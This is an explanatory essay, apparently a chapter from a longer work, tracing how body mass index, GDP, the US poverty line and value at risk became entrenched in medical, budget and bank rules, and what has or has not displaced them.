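Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In the 1830s, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet found that weight among adults rose roughly with the square of height. It would rise with the cube if tall people were enlarged copies of short ones. Quetelet wanted to describe the "average man" of a population and how other people varied around him, not to diagnose anyone.

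For much of the twentieth century, American doctors judged their patients' weight by tables from life insurance companies. The tables listed desirable weights for small, medium and large frames but didn't explain how to tell which frame a patient had. The physiologist Ancel Keys wanted a better measure for research. By then he was famous for a study of diet and heart disease in seven countries, and had appeared on the cover of Time.

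In 1972 Keys and his colleagues compared several ratios in 7,424 healthy men from five countries. They reasoned that a good index of fatness should correlate strongly with body fat and hardly at all with height. They assessed fat from skinfold thickness and, in two smaller groups, from body density. Quetelet's ratio did slightly better than weight divided by height, and Keys named it the body mass index. He described it as "if not fully satisfactory, at least as good as any other" index of relative weight.

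Keys was comparing groups, and he did not propose a BMI at which doctors should treat a patient. His team estimated that the index accounted for at most half of the variation in body fatness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. They studied only men.

### Where 25 and 30 came from

An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose the first official American cut-offs in 1985. It classed men as overweight from a BMI of 27.8 and women from 27.3, because 15% of Americans in their twenties were above those levels. In 1995 a committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed cut-offs of 25, 30 and 40. The committee admitted that its method was largely arbitrary, since members had looked at graphs of BMI against death rates and judged where the curve bent upwards. A WHO consultation in 1997 settled on 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity, and the NIH adopted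 both in 1998. The NIH's change reclassified about 30 million Americans as overweight.

Some of the people who promoted the new cut-offs had money at stake. The BMJ reported in 2006 that the International Obesity Task Force, which had helped to draft the WHO's report, received much of its funding from drug companies. A lower cut-off gives these companies more customers. But death rates do rise with BMI above 30, so the funding alone isn't a reason to dismiss the cut-off.

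Regulators and insurers soon used the index to decide who could have treatment.

| Year | Who set the rule | Treatment | BMI required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | NIH expert panel | Weight-loss surgery | 40, or 35 with a serious related illness |
| 1999 | FDA, on the label of orlistat | Weight-loss drug | 30, or 27 with another risk factor |
| 2006 | Medicare, US public insurance mainly for people over 65 | Payment for surgery | 35 with a related illness |
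| 2021 | FDA, on the label of Wegovy | Weight-loss drug | 30, or 27 with a related illness |
| 2025 | National Health Service in England | Tirzepatide, a weight-loss drug, in the first year of its introduction | 40 with four related illnesses |
| 2026 | Medicare, under a temporary scheme planned to start in July | Payment for weight-loss drugs | 35, or 30 or 27 with particular illnesses |

A person 1.70 metres tall has a BMI of 29.8 at 86 kilos and 30.1 at 87, so drinking a litre of water before the appointment can move someone past the cut-off of 30. As with the Hamilton scale in drug trials, companies and insurers had a practical reason to keep using a number that the regulator already accepted.

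### What the index gets right and wrong

Any clinic can calculate BMI with a scale and a tape measure, two nurses will get almost the same answer, and decades of records already contain the heights and weights. BMI also predicts death rates in large groups. In a 2009 analysis of 57 studies with about 900,000 adults, death rates were lowest at a BMI between 22.5 and 25, and about 30% higher for each extra 5 points above that range.

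The evidence for the BMI cut-off of 25 is weaker than for the higher ones. In 2013 Katherine Flegal and colleagues combined 97 studies with nearly 2.9 million people and found that those with a BMI between 25 and 30 had a death rate 6% lower than people of normal weight. Illness may explain some of this difference, because it can make people lose weight before they die, but researchers still disagree about how much.

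For individuals, BMI's errors are larger, and most are failures to detect excess fat. A 2008 study compared BMI with direct estimates of body fat in about 13,600 Americans. Nearly everyone with a BMI above 30 had excess fat, but only 36% of the men and 49% of the women with excess fat had a BMI that high. A rule that requires a BMI of 30 for treatment therefore seldom includes people without excess fat, but it excludes many who have it.

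The same BMI also corresponds to different risks in different populations. In a 2021 study of 1.47 million people in England, white people with a BMI of 30 had the same risk of type 2 diabetes as South Asian people at 23.9 and Black people at 28.1. English guidance accordingly uses lower cut-offs for several ethnic groups. In the kidney debate, by contrast, American doctors concluded that race did not belong in the formula. In both cases the reformers wanted to stop a rule from delaying care for people at higher risk. A BMI cut-off that depends on ethnicity still shares a problem with the kidney multiplier, because someone must decide which group a patient belongs to.

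### Attempts to move beyond BMI

In June 2023 the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, adopted a policy acknowledging that BMI was based mainly on data from earlier generations of white people, that it had caused historical harm, and that it predicts fat less well in individuals than in populations. The association did not propose abandoning BMI, but advised doctors to use it alongside other measures, such as waist circumference, and opposed using it as the only reason to refuse insurance payment.

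A commission convened by The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology went further in January 2025. It proposed that doctors confirm excess fat in patients with a high BMI by measuring the fat directly or measuring the waist, though they can assume it above a BMI of 40. If the excess fat is already impairing the organs or limiting everyday activities, the commission calls the condition "clinical obesity", an illness that needs treatment. Otherwise it calls the condition "preclinical obesity", a risk that needs monitoring and sometimes treatment.

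This would bring the diagnosis closer to what doctors want to know, whether fat is harming the patient. It would also take longer, and nurses can measure the same waist differently. Some critics feared that insurers would refuse to pay for treatment until people with preclinical obesity became ill. The new definition may also widen the category. When Lindsay Fourman and colleagues applied it to more than 300,000 Americans in 2025, the share who counted as obese rose from about 43% to about 69%, mostly because it includes people with large waists and a BMI below 30.

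Guidelines have changed more than eligibility rules. The labels of the newer American weight-loss drugs now refer to "obesity" and "overweight" without giving the numbers, but the WHO's December 2025 guideline on these drugs still defines obesity as a BMI of 30 or more. The English and Medicare schemes in the table, both later than the American Medical Association's policy, also start with a BMI threshold. They usually require a related illness as well, which is closer to the commission's idea, but cost is a more likely reason for the requirement. Both health systems needed to limit how many people could have expensive drugs, and a BMI threshold is easy to administer because every clinic can calculate BMI.

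Prestige played a bigger part in the BMI cut-offs than in the kidney formula. Keys's fame probably helped the index, though it would have appealed anyway because it was easy to use and old height and weight records were available. Quetelet had been famous too, but doctors ignored his ratio as a test of fatness for more than a century. The cut-offs of 25 and 30 owe much more to the standing of the WHO and the NIH, because the data did not single out either number. Governments have still changed them when they had reasons to. Japan counts people as obese from 25 and China from 28, though both use Quetelet's ratio.

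## How economic measures were written into budgets and bank rules

Japan and China could each choose their own cut-off for obesity because doctors don't need to compare patients between the two countries. Economic measures are harder for one country to change alone. Governments use them to set debt limits, aid budgets and bank capital requirements, so a new definition has financial consequences, and those who would lose money usually find out in advance.

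### National income and Kuznets's warning

In the early 1930s the US government had no official estimate of how far the economy had shrunk. Senator Robert La Follette thought recovery depended on federal spending and wanted to know where to direct it, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). His 1932 Senate resolution ordered estimates of national income. The Commerce Department brought in Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute, and his team's report reached the Senate in January 1934.

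Kuznets added up the market value of everything the country produced in a year and subtracted the value of the materials and equipment used to produce it. On this definition, national income fell by 53% between 1929 and 1932, while the wages, interest, dividends and other payments people received fell by 40%. Because prices had also fallen, he thought purchasing power might have dropped by closer to 25%, though he had no good price index.

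Although he thought unpaid work in the country's 30 million households was substantial, he left it out because he had no reliable way to value it. As paid work became scarce, families did more for themselves, so the estimates exaggerated the fall in what Americans produced. He also left out bootlegging and other illegal trades because he considered the law the best available guide to what society counted as a service.

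Kuznets wrote that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The total does not show who receives the income, or how hard and unpleasant the work is. The mistakes he saw "all too commonly" included treating a 30% fall in income as a 30% fall in welfare, and assuming that a country with twice another's income could carry twice the debt.

A few years later Kuznets went further and proposed subtracting things that do people a disservice, including all spending on armaments. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, a blog post, quotes this proposal and the economist Diane Coyle's explanation of why it failed. She thinks governments preparing for war wanted to know how much their countries could produce, and did not want a measure that fell whenever they bought weapons.

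Kuznets proposed leaving military output out of national income. Under that definition, if a country switched a third of its factories from civilian goods to tanks, its national income would fall by a third. A planner who wants to know the country's capacity needs a figure that counts the tanks too. The Commerce Department's wartime estimates of gross national product, which it published from 1942, included them. Kuznets himself used such estimates at the War Production Board, where he helped to show that the armed forces had ordered more than the economy could deliver. When the department kept its broad definition after the war, he objected in print. Prestige can't explain this choice, because officials adopted Kuznets's measure but overruled him about what belonged in it.

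### Treaties and aid budgets

Richard Stone, who had built Britain's wartime accounts with James Meade, led the work on the United Nations' first System of National Accounts, published in 1953. The UN revised it in 1968, 1993, 2008 and 2025, each time changing what counts. The 2008 version treated research and development as investment. When the United States adopted this and some related changes in 2013, its gross domestic product (GDP) for 2012 rose by more than 3% with no change in actual production. The 2025 version treats the depletion of oil and minerals as a cost of production, which lowers net domestic product, the figure after wear and tear, but not GDP. GDP still excludes unpaid housework such as cooking and childcare.

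Meanwhile, governments had written GDP and gross national income (GNI) into their agreements. GNI is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country.

| Rule | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| UN target for aid from rich countries, 1970 | Gross national product, now GNI | 0.7% |
| Maastricht Treaty limits for members of the EU, 1992 | GDP | Deficit of 3%, debt of 60% |
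| World Bank's cheapest loans and grants | GNI per person | Below a line that the Bank resets each year |
| NATO spending target, 2025 | GDP | 5% by 2035 |

These rules use national income to judge what a country can afford, which is close to the inference about debt that Kuznets had warned against. They also give governments a reason to care how national income is defined. In 2006 Greece announced that its economy was 25% larger than its statisticians had thought, partly because they were now estimating black-market activity. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted an increase of 9.6%, which was still enough to reduce the deficit from 3.3% of GDP to 3.0%.

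Jorgenson (2017) argues in *Production and Welfare* that people use GDP as a stand-in for welfare because the national accounts contain no measure of welfare. Proposed measures of welfare have not been simple. The UN's Human Development Index, introduced in 1990, combines income with schooling and life expectancy, so someone has to decide how much income a year of life is worth. In 2009 a French government commission under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended a set of indicators instead of a single figure.

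The UN is still working on this. In September 2024 its members asked the Secretary-General for an expert group to propose a small number of indicators that "complement and go beyond" GDP, wording that already rules out replacing it. He appointed the group in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs, and asked for its proposals during the General Assembly session that ended in September 2026. Governments must then agree on the indicators.

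GDP seems to have survived as a measure of production because it is good enough, and regular revisions have helped. Treaties keep it because switching to another measure would be difficult. Nearly every government calculates its own GDP, so no single body could withdraw the measure the way the World Bank withdrew its Doing Business ranking in 2021. But no treaty obliges newspapers to report GDP as a score of national success. They do so mostly because they want one number and nobody has agreed on another.

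### Three times the cost of food

Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, developed the American poverty line in 1963 and 1964, according to *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds* (Fisher, 1992). She wanted to compare the risk of poverty among different kinds of families with children, and did not set out to create a general measure.

Food was the only important item with generally accepted standards of need. Orshansky started with the Agriculture Department's cheapest food plan, meant for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low". It cost a nonfarm family of four about $1,043 a year. A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. She assumed that a family short of money would cut food and other spending in the same proportion, so food would still be a third of the total at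 the minimum. She multiplied $1,043 by three to get a poverty line of about $3,130.

The one-third share of income spent on food in Orshansky's poverty line came from families at all income levels. She used it as a standard, not as a description of the poor, though people often say the line assumes that poor families spend a third of their income on food.

Other defensible choices would have given much higher lines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own survey implied multiplying food costs by just over four, which would have put the line at about $4,200. Orshansky also calculated a second line from the next cheapest food plan, which came to $4,005. Of the families that spent as much on food as the economy plan cost, only about one in ten ate well. Orshansky presented the lower line as a measure of "how much, on an average, is too little". She expected the result to understate poverty because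 she was comparing an after-tax line with the Census Bureau's figures for income before tax, the only good national data available.

President Johnson announced his War on Poverty in January 1964. His economic advisers used a poverty line of $3,000 for every family, so a couple and a family of eight with the same income counted as equally poor. Orshansky thought this understated the number of poor children and extended her calculation to the whole population. In May 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency running the anti-poverty programmes, adopted the lower of her two lines.

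Social Security staff adjusted the poverty line for inflation using the food plan's price, but that price had hardly moved while other prices rose. In April 1968 they proposed recalculating the line with a newer food plan that cost 8% more, and a meeting of technical staff from several agencies agreed. Some of those agencies, including the Office of Economic Opportunity, then disowned their representatives' position. The Office was using the line to decide who could join some of its programmes, so a higher line would have affected its budgets and regulations. In July the Bureau of the Budget ordered that the line stay as it was.

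| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Recalculate with the newer food plan (8% higher) | The Bureau of the Budget refused |
| 1968 | Use a newer survey for the multiplier as well (25–30% higher) | The idea did not get beyond discussion |
| 1969 | Adjust for consumer prices in general instead of food prices | Adopted, and the line became the official statistic in August |
| 1973 | Update the food standard and the multiplier every ten years | No change |
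| 1976 | Report to Congress on alternatives | No recommendation and no change |
| 1981 | Drop the lower lines for farm families and families headed by women | Adopted |

Officials adopted the changes that had little effect on the number of people counted as poor. The interagency committee that took up the 1981 changes was supposed to look for improvements that nobody would perceive as significantly affecting that number. The 1969 settlement had also left no agency with primary responsibility for maintaining the definition of poverty and correcting its faults.

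In 1995 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended a new measure, and in 2011 the Census Bureau began publishing the Supplemental Poverty Measure, based on the panel's work. It counts tax credits, food assistance and housing subsidies as income, subtracts taxes, medical bills and the costs of working, and allows for local housing costs. It differed most from the official measure in 2021, when Congress temporarily expanded the tax credit for children. Between 2019 and 2021, child poverty fell from 12.6% to 5.2% on the supplemental measure but rose from 14.4% to 15.3% on the official one, because Orshansky's line applies to cash income before tax, which excludes tax credits.

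The government said from the start that the supplemental measure would not replace the official one or decide who could get benefits. A 1981 law requires the health department to update the administrative version of the official poverty line for changes in consumer prices, and programmes such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, set their income limits as percentages of it. Compared with the official measure, the supplemental measure gives a higher poverty rate in California, where housing is expensive, and a lower one in Mississippi, so using it for eligibility would move federal money between states.

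Switching costs explain the persistence of the poverty line better than that of any other measure discussed so far. Orshansky did not have a great reputation that might have led others to defer to her, and she pointed out the measure's faults herself. The officials who blocked the 1968 revision objected more to its consequences than to its reasoning. A second measure let the government correct the statistics without reopening the budgets tied to the original line.

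### Value at risk

Value at risk estimates how much a bank might lose on the shares, bonds and currencies it trades. It is the loss the bank expects not to exceed, with a chosen probability, over a chosen period. If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk of $1 million at the 99% level, the bank expects to lose more than $1 million on one trading day in a hundred. More exactly, the 99% value at risk is the smallest amount for which the chance of losing more is at most 1%.

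A simple way to calculate value at risk assumes that gains and losses follow a bell curve. Suppose a bank holds $50 million in each of two markets, and each holding typically moves by 1% a day, a standard deviation of $0.5 million. Losses exceed 1.65 standard deviations about 5% of the time, so each holding has a 95% value at risk of $0.83 million. If the correlation between the markets is 0.3, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5), or $0.81 million. The portfolio's value at risk is $1.33 million, less than the two holdings' values at risk added together, because the markets do not always fall together.

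Large financial firms had used calculations like this since the late 1980s. In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method, called RiskMetrics. *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes the release as a fifty-page technical document and a free data set of volatilities and correlations for about twenty markets. There was little standardisation at the time, and the method became the benchmark. Currency bankers in London welcomed it, and FX Markets' *Market Hails Morgan Release Of Risk Management System* notes that it fitted well with proposals on risk disclosure that central bankers had published shortly before.

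The bank's name must have helped, but the free data probably helped more, because a small bank could not easily have estimated the correlations itself. In a survey that year, 43% of derivatives dealers already used some form of value at risk, and another 37% planned to by the end of 1995.

### Banks' own models in the Basel rules

In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed on how much capital banks must hold. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses before depositors suffer. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for the risk of losses on traded assets, but banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) describes the main feature of its revised proposal as a response to "the industry's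 request".

A bank that chose this option had to calculate its value at risk every day, at the 99% level, for a ten-day period, from at least a year of data. Its capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's figure and three times the average of the last sixty days. Many banks got the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. A bank with an average one-day value at risk of $10 million would then need about $95 million of capital (10 × 3.16 × 3).

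Banks complained that the factor of three was too high. The Committee defended it by listing what could be wrong with the models. Large market moves are more common than a bell curve implies (the distribution has "fat tails"), the past may be a poor guide, no model adequately captures exceptional events, and many models relied on simplified methods for valuing options. So the regulators knew about serious faults when they adopted the measure, and tried to compensate for them with the multiplier.

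The United States made the option compulsory. A rule in the Federal Register (1996), the government's official journal, required any bank with significant exposure to market risk to use its own value-at-risk model by January 1, 1998.

### Two loans

The definition itself had another fault, which the multiplier did not address. For example, a bank might make two loans to unconnected borrowers. Each loan has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. The table shows the loans separately and together, with risk measured at the 95% level.

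| | One loan | Both loans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing nothing | 96% | 92.16% |
| Chance of losing 100 | 4% | 7.68% |
| Chance of losing 200 | 0% | 0.16% |
| Value at risk | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 103.2 |

A single loan has a 4% chance of any loss, which is under 5%, so its value at risk is 0. Two such loans held together have a 7.84% chance of some loss, which is over 5%, so their combined value at risk is 100.

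Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one loan, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of cases in which the bank loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the two loans together, it consists of the 0.16% in which the bank loses 200 and 4.84% in which it loses 100, so the average is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2. This is well below the 160 from adding the separate figures, as it should be, because two unconnected borrowers are unlikely to default together.

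A bank that lent 200 to one of these borrowers instead of 100 to each would have a value at risk of 0 and an expected shortfall of 160. Capital rules based on value at risk would thus reward it for lending everything to a single borrower. Adding up the values at risk of separate trading desks is also unsafe, since the total can be smaller than the value at risk of the whole bank.

A risk measure is subadditive if the measured risk of two portfolios combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk is subadditive when returns follow a bell curve, as in the example of the two markets, but not in general.

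### Critics who published in time

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath described this problem in Risk magazine in November 1997, before most of the rules took effect, and published the full theory in 1999. They called a measure "coherent" if it met four conditions. Adding cash to a portfolio must reduce its risk by the same amount, a portfolio that always does worse than another must be riskier, doubling a portfolio must double its risk, and the risk of a combined portfolio must not exceed the sum of the risks of its parts (subadditivity). Value at risk fails only the last condition. They proposed measures based on the average loss beyond a threshold, which other researchers soon refined into expected shortfall.

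*The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) raised a practical objection in the month that American banks had to comply with the rules. It argued that most methods then in use underestimated value at risk, and that banks might avoid the better methods available because a lower estimate let them hold less capital.

By 2001 the Committee was planning to let banks use similar models for loans and for losses from fraud, error and system failures. In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) told the Committee that it had chosen poor measures when better ones were available. They pointed out that value at risk can be $1 million whether the most a bank could lose is $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank can even move risk outside the measure by selling options that lose money only in the worst 1% of cases. Forecasts from common models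 for the same asset could differ by a factor of about five.

Daníelsson and his colleagues had a broader worry about what would happen if every bank used the same kind of model. When prices fall, measured risk rises, and banks that are short of capital have to sell, which pushes prices down again. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, after many banks and hedge funds had made the same bet and tried to get out of it at the same time. Daníelsson and his colleagues blamed similar trading strategies for that fall. Their simulations, whose results depend on the assumptions used, also suggested that value-at-risk rules could cause the collapse of a market that would otherwise have survived.

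In the measure's defense, *Subadditivity re–examined* found that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, so the two-loan problem was not by itself a reason to choose a more complicated measure. Daníelsson co-wrote the paper. Ordinary shares and currencies behave more like the two markets than the two loans. The problem is greatest with assets that nearly always pay out but occasionally lose a great deal, and by the early 2000s banks were putting more of those on their trading books.

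Value at risk therefore only partly fits the idea that flawed measures become established before anyone can challenge them. In January 1996 the Basel Committee had listed the measure's weaknesses but had no fully worked-out alternative. By 2001 it had an alternative, along with a warning whose introduction ended "Reconsider before it is too late." The *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), as revised in November 2005, still allowed banks to use their own models. By then banks had trained staff and built systems around value at risk, and supervisors had approved those systems.

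### The losses of 2007 and 2008

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If such moves followed a bell curve, a daily loss of even seven standard deviations would be expected about once in three billion years of trading, so it is sensible to conclude that they did not.

UBS, the Swiss bank, lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. Its report to shareholders attributed about half of that to the safest-rated slices of bundled mortgage debt. Based on past price movements, traders had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses on many of these slices. The bank's risk system then counted the positions as fully hedged, so they added nothing to its value at risk. The bank held tens of billions of dollars of these positions, which were much like the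 loan with a 4% chance of losing 100.

In 2009 the Basel Committee acknowledged that most banks' trading losses in the crisis had been far higher than the capital its market risk rules required. Guegan and Tarrant (2011) concluded that regulators should make banks report several risk measures instead of one.

It is unclear whether expected shortfall would have protected any bank. If UBS's system assumed that a hedged position could not lose money, the average of its worst losses was also zero. A model with only calm years in its data will produce a low figure for both value-at-risk and expected shortfall. The Committee's first change, in 2009, added a second value-at-risk figure calculated from a year of severe losses, which addressed the calm data but kept the definition of value-at-risk.

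### Who calculates the number

Under the Basel rules, each bank built the model that determined how much capital it had to hold. In the earlier cases, someone other than the regulated party usually supplied the measure. A drug company cannot write its own version of Hamilton's scale, and a patient does not choose the formula used to estimate his kidney function.

Regulators backtested the models by comparing each day's forecast with what happened. A good 99% model should be wrong on about 2.5 of 250 trading days, and the Committee raised the multiplier only if a bank had five or more such days. A model that was wrong twice as often as it should be would still pass about 44% of the time. The test also treated a loss just over the limit the same as a ruinous one. Daníelsson and his colleagues had noted another weakness in the arrangement, that banks could hire far more specialists than their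 supervisors could.

The best-known example of a convenient model came from J.P. Morgan, by then JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012 its London investment office was close to its risk limits when the bank approved a new value-at-risk model, which cut the office's figure overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The model turned out to contain spreadsheet errors, and the office's trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

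In a study published in 2013, the Basel Committee gave a group of large banks the same imaginary portfolio to assess, and the capital they calculated ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of that spread came from choices that supervisors had approved or imposed, so banks could get different answers without cheating.

### The slow move to expected shortfall

In 2012 the Committee proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall. It adopted the change in 2016 and revised it in 2019. Banks that use their own models must now calculate the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, using data that include a period of stress, and allow more time for selling assets that are hard to sell. On a bell curve this average is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the old 99% value at risk, at 2.33. The new measure requires more capital only where large losses are more common than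 on a bell curve, which is what its supporters wanted.

Supervisors still use value at risk for one purpose, backtesting, because counting the days on which a bank lost more than a given amount is much easier than checking a forecast of an average over rare events.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Committee first wanted the rules in place by 2019, then by 2022 and then by 2023.

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
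|---|---|
| Canada, Japan, China | In force for large banks since about 2024 |
| Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong | In force since 2025 |
| European Union | Postponed twice, to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Due in January 2027, with banks' own models following in 2028 |
| United States | Proposed in 2023 and not in force |

In the United States, the EU and Britain, where many of the largest trading banks are, value at risk still determines how much capital banks that use their own models must hold, about 29 years after the article in Risk. The EU cited the American delay in replacing the measure as a reason for its own, because it did not want European banks to hold more capital than their competitors. No regulator seriously defended value at risk as the better measure.

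Prestige explains at most how value at risk got started, through J.P. Morgan's release of its method, which the Basel rules did not require. The difficulty of switching explains some of the delay in replacing it, because banks have to rebuild their data systems and each country loses if it moves first. Banks' interests explain more here than in any of the medical or school cases. Banks asked to use their own models, objected to the multiplier that made those models expensive to use, and lobbied against the parts of the new rules that raised their capital requirements. The Basel Committee has since limited how far a bank's own models can lower its total requirement below what the standard formulas give, which reduces the possible saving. Many large banks have decided that their own models are not worth the trouble and plan to use the standard formula for market risk.

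## What has removed entrenched measures, and which ones fell early

In the United States and the European Union, value at risk still helps to set banks' capital 29 years after four critics published the case against it. Scientists dropped the count of 48 human chromosomes almost as soon as somebody published a better one. The table compares these two measures with ten others. It counts each delay from the first serious criticism, and choosing that criticism is partly a matter of judgement. For the Hamilton scale, counting from 1979, when the rival Montgomery-Åsberg scale appeared, would add 25 years to the delay.

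| Measure | In use from | First serious published criticism | Replaced | Years from criticism to replacement | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 human chromosomes | 1921 | 1956 | 1956 | Under 1 | New technique |
| Race term in kidney equations | 1999 | About 2019 | 2021 | 2 | Organised campaign |
| Speed of light, 1935 value | 1935 | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | New technique |
| Millikan's electron charge | 1913 | 1929 | 1936 | 7 | New technique |
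| World Bank's Doing Business ranking | 2003 | 2008 | 2021 | 13 | Staff reports of altered data |
| Selection at eleven in England | 1944 | 1957 | By 1974 in most areas | 17 | Parents' complaints and a change of government policy |
| BMI cut-offs of 25 and 30 | 1997 | 2008 | Still in use | 18 so far | |
| Hamilton's depression scale | 1960 | 2004 | Still in use | 22 so far | |
| Value at risk in bank rules | 1996 | 1997 | About 2024 in some countries | 27, or 29 so far | Financial crisis |
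| American poverty line | 1965 | 1965 | Still in use | 61 so far | |
| National income as a sign of welfare | 1934 | 1934 | Still in use | 92 so far | Regular revisions, no replacement |
| Intelligence tests | 1916 | 1922 | Still in use | 104 so far | Regular revisions, no replacement |

The accepted values for the chromosome count and the two physical constants went unchallenged for 12 to 35 years and were then abandoned within seven. Early criticism by itself has done little to remove most of the economic measures. Kuznets and Orshansky pointed out the main faults of their own measures at the start, and critics identified those of value at risk within a year, yet all three measures are still in use.

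A physicist who learns of a better value for a constant can use it immediately without permission, while a bank or a welfare office has to wait for a regulator or a legislature to change the measure it uses. Criticism of a constant's old value also tends to come with a replacement, measured by a method such as X-rays or radar.

The losses of 2007 and 2008 led the Basel Committee to propose a replacement for value at risk after a decade of argument had failed to. But the proposal came only in 2012, and by the time banks had to comply, the pressure from the crisis had faded. Campaigners against the race term in the kidney equations succeeded in about two years. The change they wanted was cheap because laboratories could keep the same blood test and update their software. The equation based on cystatin C, which required a different test, had not been widely adopted.

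### After a star scientist dies

The cases in the table don't fit well with the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. If respect for a founder protects a measure, the measure should be easier to remove after the founder dies. But Michelson died before his team published the 1935 value for the speed of light, Millikan and Painter both lived to see their numbers corrected, and the measures of Kuznets and Hamilton have stayed in use since the two men died in the 1980s.

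A dozen stories can't settle the matter, but *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the idea on a large scale. The study covered 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen by their citations, grants, patents and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

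The team defined a field around each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life. They used an algorithm that finds articles on similar topics from their titles, abstracts and keywords, without using data on citations or collaborations. This gave 3,076 narrow fields. For comparison, they built 31,142 fields in the same way around living stars of similar age, whose papers had appeared in the same journals in the same years and had drawn similar numbers of citations. They measured the effect of a death as the change in the dead star's fields minus the change in the matched ones. The counts exclude the star's own papers.

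| Papers in the field | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By anyone | 5% more, not clearly different from zero |
| By the star's former co-authors | 21% fewer |
| By scientists who had never written with the star | 8.6% more |
| By the same outsiders, among the most cited 1% of all papers | 38% more |
| By the same outsiders, among the least cited quarter | 3% fewer, not clearly different from zero |

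After five years, the extra papers from outsiders had made up for the loss of the co-authors' work. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and were not the star's old competitors. They worked on the field's central questions but cited more recent research, and mostly did not build on the star's papers.

Stars seldom kept people out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on a panel awarding federal grants in their last five years, and three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were unwilling to challenge a dominant figure. After the star's death, outsiders' papers increased by about 13% in fields where the star's citations had been above the group's median, and by about 4%, which could be chance, where they had been below it. Co-authors may have guarded some fields after the death. Outsiders published 14% more where few co-authors sat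 on grant panels, but no more where many did. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because fields with well-connected co-authors may differ in other ways.

This is good evidence that authority holds some challengers back, but a rise of 8.6% is too small to explain why a measure would last for decades after its faults were known. The newcomers also seldom overturned what the field believed, and they wrote no more papers in total, so their extra papers in these fields meant fewer in others. The study covers only the life sciences and follows papers, not instruments. For measures that a government or an international body sponsors, the nearest parallel is probably the well-connected co-authors, since an institution can keep supporting a measure after any one person dies.

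### The ranking that the World Bank withdrew

But an institution can decide to end a measure. Economists at the World Bank built the first version of the Doing Business indicators for the Bank's 2002 World Development Report, and the Bank published the first separate report in 2003. By 2020 the report covered 191 countries and 11 topics, such as registering a company, getting an electricity connection and paying taxes. The Bank combined the scores into a single ranking.

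To make countries comparable, the World Bank asked local experts, mostly lawyers and accountants, about an imaginary firm that obeyed every rule. The tax questions assumed a maker of ceramic flowerpots with 60 employees, and the bankruptcy questions assumed a hotel with 201. According to *Doing Business*, a review that the Bank commissioned (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), newspapers put the resulting ranking on their front pages, politicians used it in election campaigns, and the Bank drew on the indicators to justify, design or monitor 681 projects with $15.5 billion of lending.

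The World Bank's independent evaluation unit criticized the method early. Its assessment, *Doing Business* (2008), found that some figures relied on one or two informants, and that a single firm had supplied the tax data for 142 countries. Most of the indicators rewarded less regulation, so a country could rank high because it had good rules or because it had hardly any. Small changes in a score could also move a country many places in the ranking. The evaluators nevertheless thought the indicators reliably measured what they were meant to measure and had started useful debates. Managers promised to use more informants, kept the tax rate in the ranking and denied that the method treated less regulation as always better.

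In 2013 a second panel, led by the South African planning minister Trevor Manuel, told the Bank to drop the overall ranking, according to the Associated Press' *World Bank urged to scrap ‘Doing Business’ index*. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, replied in a statement that "rankings have been part of its success" (World Bank, 2013). His argument was reasonable, since few people would have read 11 separate tables.

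There was also reason to doubt that the scores described what firms went through. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared them with the Bank's separate survey of real businesses. Across countries, the correlation between the two measures of the time needed to start a business was almost zero. The questions were not identical, because the survey asked how long it had taken to get an operating licence. Alfaro and colleagues accept that both figures could be accurate, one for the law as written and the other for what happens in practice, but a government that wanted to help its firms needed to know what happened in practice.

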